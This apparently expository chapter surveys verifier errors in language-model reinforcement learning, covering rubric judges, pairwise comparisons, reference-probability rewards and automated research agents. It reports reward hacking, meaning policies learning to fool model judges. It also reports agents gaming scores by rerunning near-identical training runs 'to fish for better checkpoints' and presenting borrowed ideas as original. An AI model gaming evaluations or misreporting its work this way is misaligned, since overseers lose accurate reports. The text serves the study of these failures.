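A developer watching a training run sees the reward, which rises whether the policy is learning the task or the verifier's mistakes. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the reward rises while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct attempt. Let A be the share of attempts it accepts and h the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. The share of attempts that are correct is then

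p = A × (1 − h).

If A rises from 50% to 80% while h rises from 20% to 60%, the reward improves by 30 points but correctness drops from 40% to 32%. At any moment, correctness falls if

A × (growth of h) > (1 − h) × (growth of A).

The left side is what the policy loses when a larger share of accepted attempts is wrong, and the right side is what it gains when more attempts pass.

Two things can make h grow. Training reinforces accepted errors in proportion to how common they already are, so a large share tends to grow larger. Whatever distinguishes correct attempts from rejected ones may also favour the accepted errors even more. In a simple simulation, reward and correctness both improved when h started at 10%. When h started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and when h started at 50%, correctness fell throughout.

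Moya and colleagues also tested a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a task that required replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% of all its answers to those problems were correct.

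No analysis of the training record alone can reliably detect whether a verifier is accepting wrong attempts. The same policy and verifier could be used in two situations, one where every accepted attempt is correct and one where some are wrong. When the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the attempts, rewards and updates follow the same course, so an alarm based only on that record would go off equally often in both. Moya and colleagues show in the same way that a developer who knows that errors exist still can't tell which accepted attempts are wrong, and that no automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce the errors without also reducing correct answers.

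The proof concerns what can be guaranteed when the verdicts are the only information about the task. A programmer who reads the accepted attempts may well spot a trick, but only by using knowledge of programming that the verdicts don't contain. Any remedy for exploitable errors needs outside information of this kind.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the errors are random and a developer knows their rates, a simple formula removes their average effect. It replaces the reward r with

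(r − FPR) / J.

If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong attempts (FPR = 0.10) and rejects 30% of correct ones (FNR = 0.30), the corrected reward is 1.5 for an accepted attempt and −0.17 for a rejected one. Correct attempts then average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The corrected rewards become larger and noisier as J (1 − FPR − FNR) shrinks. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it.

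Cai and colleagues developed a second version of the correction that needs only the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. They estimated this rate by sending about 10% of the rejected attempts to a small model. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting for verifier errors raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the experimenters made the verifier reject certain formats. With the errors of real verifiers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had measured on labelled answers.

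Correcting for a verifier's error rates can't repair an answer key that contains the model's own mistakes. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the correction failed even with the true error rates, and only rechecking the answers helped. Nobody has tested this kind of correction against errors that a policy can exploit. Xin points out that the corrections take error rates as inputs, but the harm from systematic errors depends on their pattern.

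### Better verifiers and outside checks

The trained policy also improves when a language model rechecks the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The combination of rule-based checker and language model that Huang and colleagues tested added 2.3 points. Both methods address natural false negatives but can introduce new false positives, and TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

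After policies had learned to exploit model judges, retraining the judges on known tricks reduced the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42, according to Gupta and Joshi. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. However, a new search still found tricks that worked on the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

Another option is to use a trusted verifier for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues found that with a perfect check at every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required a perfect check at every second step. The policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to reason correctly alongside it. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the computing power spent on steps without the trusted check produced no useful signal.

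Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted attempts. Their method lowers the probability of the errors it finds, but removes any part of that adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. Probability taken from accepted errors therefore goes to correct answers. On the digit task, auditing every accepted attempt raised accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The task had only one trick to find, so a quarter of the attempts was a generous sample. The audits were also free, because the experimenters had the right answers. If a specialist charged $50 per audit, checking a quarter of the accepted attempts would add an average of $12.50 per accepted attempt, about 600 times the cost of generating and checking an attempt at the prices used earlier.

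Repairing the verifier, where possible, takes fewer resources because one repair benefits all later attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that examining 16 attempts per task was enough to predict where MBPP's tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false positives. Rajan's automated procedure fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60.

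## Writing and judgment: substitutes for a verifier

Engineers can repair an incomplete test suite because they know what the program should do, but a short story, a summary or a piece of medical advice has no single correct output. Thousands of stories can answer the same prompt equally well, so a developer can't use one as the answer key, and nobody can write a short program that distinguishes a good story from a dull one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open-ended tasks like these make up 56.4% of what people use language models for.

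Experts also disagree about quality. When three professional annotators compared 500 pairs of stories for Motwani and colleagues, all three preferred the same story in 70.8% of cases. Two annotators therefore agreed about 80% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. A model judge that matched one annotator perfectly would still differ from another on about one pair in five.

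### Rubrics scored by a model judge

A rubric is a written list of criteria that replaces one vague question about quality with several narrower ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a medical example. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria:

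- **Essential (weight 1.0 each):** apply the formula; recommend about 150 units.
- **Important (0.7 each):** explain why the first dose is only partial; show the calculation and then the safer dose; use the patient's data correctly.
- **Optional (0.3):** note that the acidity is severe.
- **Pitfall (0.9):** avoid recommending the full dose without mentioning its risks.

A model judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

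total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer might apply the formula, use the data correctly and note the severity, but recommend all 780 units without a warning. It would score (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3)/5.3 = 0.38, whereas a pass/fail check would give it zero. The partial score helps a policy that can't yet answer well, but it also means dangerous advice can outscore a vaguer, harmless answer in the same group.

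Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write such rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best results came from giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with training on 1-to-10 scores given without a rubric, this improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

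GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the policy learning to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. That can't explain the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, varying what the judge could see.

| What the judge had besides the question and the attempt | HealthBench score after training |
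|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics therefore still depended on an answer that someone had supplied. Like an answer key, that answer is written once per question and then used to grade every attempt. Training the model to copy the expert answers gave only 20.4%, so the answers were more useful for writing rubrics than for imitation. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

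### When the judge misapplies the rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

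Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted medical criteria in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected them in 6.8%, taking the panel's majority as correct. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 3.2%. To see how training changed these errors, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25 steps which criteria the judge had newly begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

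| Judge used in training | Wrong new credits, medicine | Wrong new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The new credits contained far more errors than the judge's verdicts as a whole, so a judge that is right on 83% of criteria can still be wrong about most of what the policy is learning. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in wrong credits under the weaker judge.

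Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit into three kinds of about equal size. The judge accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, gave credit for a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions, so a stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

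They also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its context, and the developer measures how much less probable those answers are under the policy when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. The rubric's text supplies information that the verdicts lack, so this is consistent with the proof that verdicts alone can't reveal a verifier's errors. The measurement doesn't identify which credits are wrong.

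Policies find some of a judge's weaknesses faster than others. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. They report that policies began to exploit six of eight such biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

### When the rubric leaves something out

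Even a perfect judge can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with the medical model trained under the stronger judge. Using the rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%.

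On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about one point, but lowered factual correctness and relevance by about a point each and conciseness by almost three. The answers became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid, so a policy can earn most of the weight by adding material.

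This imbalance is hard to fix, because someone writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs but not every way it might mislead. Gunjal and colleagues found in one of their tests that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to the final score. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires knowing in advance how the model will fail.

A stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it by about four fifths in science. Even so, when the panel judged without rubrics, it preferred the trained science model on only 37.6% of prompts. The evidence is limited because the panel's overall judgments may have their own biases and each setting had only one training run. The link between the rubrics' imbalance and the longer answers is also only a correlation.

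### Comparing attempts instead of scoring them

Asking which of two stories is better avoids having to decide what a score of 7 means. It also produces a ranking when a judge scoring the stories individually would give every one in a group 9 out of 10, and identical scores would leave GRPO without a signal.

Motwani and colleagues first checked whether a model can recognize a better story than it usually writes. They define its generative ability as the average quality of a single attempt and its self-verification ability as the average quality of the attempt it picks from N. The gap is

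average quality of the pick from N − average quality of one attempt.

The experiment tests a best-of-N version of the generation-verification gap. A model compared every pair among N stories and picked the story that won most often, and GPT-5.2 then judged the picks against other stories. With Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, picking from even two stories helped, and the advantage grew with N and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model. Because GPT-5.2 was the judge, the result shows that the small models' preferences agree with those of a much stronger model, not necessarily with those of readers.

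The training method turns this gap into a reward. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot coherence. A story that wins five of its seven comparisons scores 5/7, or about 0.71, on that criterion.

The criteria also change during training. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, performance on it kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, before the policy over-optimizes the last one. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With five criteria, the newest counts for 1/2 and each of the other four for 1/8.

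With a fixed rubric and ordinary scores, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against its untrained version levelled off at 55% to 65% within a few hundred steps. With comparisons and changing criteria, the win rate kept rising, to about 75% by step 1,300. The three human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the untrained model 70.5% of the time.

The comparisons seem to explain most of the gain in fiction. They gave a win rate of 69.6% with all the criteria present from the start, while the full method, which changes the criteria, gave 73.9%. Other orderings of the criteria gave between 73.9% and 81.0%, so the order mattered more than the 4.3 points added by changing the criteria. Changing the criteria did keep the policy's output more varied.

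On HealthBench, the changing criteria mattered more. The full method, with 13 general criteria, raised the untrained model's score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. Changing the criteria but using ordinary scores raised it almost as much, by 13.4%. Motwani and colleagues explain this by arguing that a judge can meaningfully score a criterion such as listing a treatment's side effects, but not one such as having a clear plot.

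The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and other models judged the results except in the human comparison. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus chose them 59.2% of the time, but Claude gave the trained model slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained one.

Many models change their answer to a comparison when the two candidates swap places. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests 14 models on 502 two-way choices, therefore asks every question in both orders and counts it as correct only if both answers are right. A training method can also ask in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, but this doubles the number of comparisons.

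### Rewarding the probability of a reference text

A developer who has a good reference answer can use the policy itself to measure how well an attempt leads up to that answer. In VeriFree, the policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi note that when only one answer is correct, this reward equals that of an exact-match check on average. For example, if the policy would write the reference answer 30% of the time after some line of reasoning, an exact-match check would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree would give 0.3 every time, because its reward doesn't depend on which answer the policy happens to write.

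The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks quickly with length. A 300-token reference whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁹⁰. RLPR, a related method, averages the token probabilities instead. If the tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their product is 0.08 but their average is 0.63, so one unexpected word lowers the score much less. On general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model judge.

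These methods need no judge, but they reward the reference's wording and give too little credit to correct paraphrases. This is a minor problem for an answer like "nitrogen" but a serious one for a story, because no amount of planning lets a model predict another writer's sentences. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* that the experiments with VeriFree and RLPR used reference answers of only about ten words.

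Jiang and colleagues tried RLPR on longer answers, using 10,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model. RLPR averaged 36.7 on five tests of open-ended writing and instruction-following, barely above the 36.3 from copying the reference answers and below the 37.2 from a rubric judge.

Their own method reached 39.8 without any model judge during training. Before training, a language model picks out the keywords for each important point in the reference and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. The content reward for each point depends on how many of its keywords appear in the same order as in the reference. If a point has four keywords and an attempt contains the first, third and fourth in order, the attempt gets 3/4 for that point. Training with these checks took only 0.71% more computing power than training with random rewards. But the checks don't assess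 meaning, so a sentence that denies the reference's claim can get full marks if it contains the same keywords in order. None of the checks tests whether the answer is true.

### Hiding a checkable fact in an open task

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, add a question with a known answer to the task. In their method, SpyRL, five copies of the policy each summarize a document, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked. Each copy then reads all the summaries and votes on which one the spy wrote. The program chose the spy at random, so it can score every vote exactly.

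The votes also determine the rewards for the summaries. Suppose the spy gets three votes, another writer gets two, and the other three get none. With the method's two adjustable constants set to 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, the writer with two votes gets −0.875, and the other three get +1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero, so writers can gain only by looking better informed than the others.

Only the voters' reward is strictly verifiable. The writers' reward still comes from model judgments, although training the voters on the spy's identity rewards careful judgment. The method works to the extent that incomplete information makes a summary worse. In 100 games for each task, GPT-4o did rank the texts with more votes lower in quality. But the game also rewards a spy for hiding gaps in its information, which could teach a model to invent plausible details.

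In a blind evaluation, ten doctoral students compared stories by a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with stories by its untrained version. They preferred the trained model's stories on 80% of prompts from one collection and 85% from another. Wang and colleagues also compared the method with rubric rewards, using GPT-4o to pick the better story. The model trained with their method won 59.3% and 56.2% of comparisons against a model trained with a 27-billion-parameter rubric judge, and just under half against one trained with GPT-4o as the rubric judge. GPT-4o may have favoured the model it had helped to train.

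### Judging proofs written in prose

Mathematicians largely agree on whether a proof is valid, but a program can check it only if someone translates it into Lean. To check proofs written in ordinary prose, DeepSeek trained a language model as the verifier for DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. The verifier lists a proof's errors and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on the output format and on how closely its scores matched those of human experts.

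A verifier can earn that reward by giving a flawed proof the correct low score while listing errors that the proof doesn't contain. DeepSeek therefore trained a second checker to decide whether the listed errors were real, and included its verdict in the verifier's reward. The policy then trained on the verifier's scores for its proofs. It was also rewarded for assessing its own proofs accurately, so reporting an error brought more reward than hiding it.

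As the policy improved, its errors became harder for the verifier to find. DeepSeek produced new labels without experts by running the verifier many times on each difficult proof and keeping the objections that repeated checks confirmed. Extra computing power improves the verdicts because confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. However, a flawed proof is still labeled correct if every run misses its errors.

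Other attempts to judge reasoning show how easily a judge can reward style instead of logic. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution. Merely rephrasing the answers of a policy trained against such a model removed 43% of its gain in reward. In another experiment, the judge accepted answers that only looked like the start of an argument, and the policy learned to produce them. Eventually, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

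### Judges where expertise matters

Many tasks depend on judgments that even specialists find hard, such as which research project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make such judgments about proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test includes only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident in their preference. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them.

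With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 was worse than the researchers but barely distinguishable from guessing.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The labels also record researchers' preferences, and only carrying out the projects could show which would succeed.

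A judge with 60% accuracy gives a weak training signal. If its errors were random, the better proposal would win a comparison only 20 percentage points more often than the worse one, compared with 54 points with a researcher as judge and 100 with a perfect judge. Learning would be slow but possible. However, a policy could also learn to exploit whatever misleads the judge, which could eliminate the 20-point advantage.

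Deciding what to test is a similar kind of judgment. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create benchmarks for other agents. When the agent chose the subject and wrote the tasks itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, so the benchmark was too easy to be useful. For a benchmark about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version the agent built from a person's one-sentence instruction and 65.9 on the version it built from a person's detailed plan and sources. Each benchmark had only ten tasks. Li and colleagues expect the human contribution to matter less as models improve.

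### What more computing power can fix

These substitutes take more computation than comparing an answer with a key, but most remain affordable.

| Check | Work during training | What someone must supply first |
|---|---|---|
| Program tests | One run of the test suite per attempt | Tests |
| Rubric judge | One reading of each attempt, with a verdict or score | A rubric, usually based on a reference answer |
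| Comparisons on 13 criteria | 364 comparisons for every eight attempts | One list of criteria |
| Probability of a reference | One pass of the policy over the reference per attempt | A reference text |
| Keywords and style checks | 0.71% extra computation | Reference texts |
| Spy game | Five votes for every five texts | Source texts |

Wang and colleagues spent about $900 on GPT-4o as a rubric judge for 50 training steps with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts attempts, each check cost about 1.8 cents. At two cents per attempt, an accepted example would then cost about 80% more than with a test that costs a tenth of a cent. The 27-billion-parameter judge cost about $200, or 0.4 cents per check. Both are far cheaper than a specialist at $50.

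Comparisons are the exception, because their number grows with the square of the group size. Eight attempts form 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons, or about 45 per attempt. Thirty-two attempts would need 6,448, or about 200 per attempt. Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament that compares each story with only a few others of similar strength.

More computing power can reduce errors that vary from one verdict to the next. Asking a judge to compare each pair of answers in both orders cancels much of the position bias, and combining verdicts from several judges also helps. If 13 judges were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 77% of the time, as often as the researchers in *TASTE*. But real judges share many of their mistakes, and repeated verdicts from one model share even more. If a judge consistently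 prefers long answers, combining a thousand of its verdicts will not remove that preference and will make the result reflect it more reliably.

A stronger judge also removes some of the consistent errors, as the change from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-OSS-120B did. But it can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks, settle a disagreement between experts or determine how a research project will turn out. It can also make cheating harder to notice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with ordinary judges learned to fool those judges, at every judge size tested. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policies learned to write texts that also fooled the stronger judge the researchers used to measure true quality. One such policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

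Finding that kind of failure takes readers who aren't part of the training loop. If they notice that the answers have become bloated, the developer can add a criterion against it and apply it to every later attempt with little effort. But the policy then adapts to the new criterion, and the readers have to check the answers again.

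## Science and long projects: checks that take time

The question of whether eating only bison and broccoli harms people's health has a true answer, which a disagreement about a story may not, but finding it takes years. Wei remarks that many scientific hypotheses are harder to test than to propose.

Slow verification adds delay as well as cost, because training has to wait for each verdict. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 training steps, each of which used the policy from the previous step. If every verdict took five years, the same run would take 52,000 years, even if the developer could afford to test all the diets in a step at the same time. If every verdict took half an hour, the run would take about seven months. Wei says progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster.

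### Starting again from the same point

A quick check may not be enough either. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, asked why AI had improved more slowly at computer use than at programming. Computer use means operating ordinary websites and applications as a person would, and the result is easy to check, for example by seeing whether an item was ordered. Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run a great many attempts in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each try to add the same missing feature to their own copy of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all tried to go through the same checkout.

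Karpathy calls this condition resettability, and Patel adds that it matters so much because models need far more examples than people do, so they can't make up for a shortage of attempts by learning more from each one. Developers can build copies of Gmail or Slack for agents to practise on, but so far this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies itself.

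Patel also names two other causes of the slow progress. Models see much less good visual data than text in pre-training, and video fills their working memory at about a million tokens an hour. Programming has the advantage on both of these and on repeatability, so comparing it with computer use can't separate the three causes. An agent practising on a copy of a shop's website has the same pre-training and sees the same screens as one on the real site, so rapid improvement on the copy would point to repeatability. Giving agents a text-only version of the live site would test whether the other two causes matter. Patel reports neither test, so computer use shows only that an easy check doesn't guarantee fast progress.

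Patel's other examples are winning court cases, building businesses and helping candidates win elections. Lawyers work mostly with text, so a shortage of visual data can't explain much there. But these tasks differ from programming in more than repeatability, because the verdict comes late and luck affects it. Suppose a new style of argument raises a law firm's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, the firm would have to argue about 1,560 cases in each style. A simulator could run that many attempts in an afternoon, but the firm would need years, and the law and the firm's opponents would change in the meantime. Elections are even harder to learn from, since a campaign gets one result and can't rerun the vote to see which decision mattered.

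A developer could stage mock trials with a model as the judge, which would make the attempts fast and repeatable. The policy would then learn to persuade that model, so the training would have all the weaknesses of model judges.

A large volume of feedback can sometimes make up for the lack of identical starting points. Cursor Tab, a programming tool that predicts a user's next edit, learns from which suggestions people accept as they work, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. No two requests start from quite the same place, but they all share one objective. Lawsuits are filed far too rarely to provide feedback at this volume.

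Patel's more speculative proposal is for a model to build its own simulation of the world and practise in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, would probably beat a human novice after both had spent two hours on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. Unlike an Atari game, a market or a jury is too complex to simulate well, so a model that practised in such a simulation would probably learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes.

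### Replacing the experiment with a calculation

Some problems need no experiment because a computer can calculate how good a solution is. Google's AlphaEvolve tackles such problems by searching for programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which runs a program and returns a score. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats.

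AlphaEvolve uses the scores to choose which programs to keep, but it doesn't change the language model's parameters. It therefore uses computing power to solve one problem rather than to train a policy for many. Wei points out that this amounts to overfitting, which is usually a fault in machine learning. Here it does no harm, because the user wants only the answer to that problem.

In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications for 2 × 2 matrices, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. A program can check the new method by expanding its formulas, comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication, and counting the multiplications.

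The number of multiplications is the right score for finding the smallest possible count, but it is a poor measure of a program's speed because it ignores additions and the time spent moving numbers through memory. Someone who wants a faster program would do better to time it on a real chip, though the fastest program in that test might be fast only on that chip.

Finding a score that captures the aim can take longer than the search. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out only when they saw early results. In the empirical sciences, the calculation also has to predict what an experiment would find. For example, a molecule that binds perfectly to a protein in a simulation may do nothing for a patient.

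### Training runs as a check on research ideas

Machine-learning research lies between mathematics and medicine in how easily ideas can be checked. Testing an idea takes an experiment, but the experiment is a training run, which a computer can carry out unattended and restart from the same data and parameters. A small run takes minutes.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner used this property in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and receive a score. At $2 per GPU-hour, the training for one check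 costs about a dollar, a thousand times the price of the $0.001 check used earlier. That is still cheap enough to try about 150 methods per failure.

The score was the geometric mean of how much of the distance to a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one of the benchmarks. A further benchmark was hidden from the agents, and the evaluator rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

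For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%. On the seven failures for which the 28 researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

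This was possible because people had chosen the benchmarks, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each before accepting it. Their choices mattered because methods optimized on a single benchmark didn't generalize. The check on general abilities was coarse. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, but the evaluator rejected a method only if a drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The agents also have nothing to optimize when nobody has built a benchmark for a failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days, because each check would take days too.

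The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. This works because scores vary between training runs. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the average.

Epoch AI used the same trick in a harder test. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a post-training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had 3,000 GPU-hours each, no internet access, and no knowledge of the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also slowed training, so the figure fell to 15% at equal training time. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

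Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. Benchmark scoring was automatic, but people had to read the work to exclude the reruns, insist on a comparison at equal training time, and decide whether anything was original. Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its result, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle. The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

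Both studies used the scores to select methods and left the agents unchanged. An independent project, *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, trains its agent on the outcomes. The agent, Qwen3-14B, edits a script that trains a small language model. A remote machine runs the script, and the small model's error on unseen text determines the reward. The project trained the agent for 495 steps with the SDPO algorithm. Each attempt requires its own training run, so this loop is practical only while the runs are short.

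### Research questions without a score

Much research has no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors review the results. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs.

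The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started from reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals, found nothing, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

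The agents needed a reviewer to tell them that a hypothesis deserved a better test, and no program could have made that judgment. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could supply a reward for reinforcement learning if it judged research reliably. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well on them. That reviewer's J would be zero, because it would accept no attempts, whether correct or wrong.

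Human peer review is a weak verifier too. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. The original authors know more than ordinary reviewers, but they knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they may have preferred their own approach. They also take days to review one paper, which is fast enough for occasional evaluation of a model but far too slow for training.

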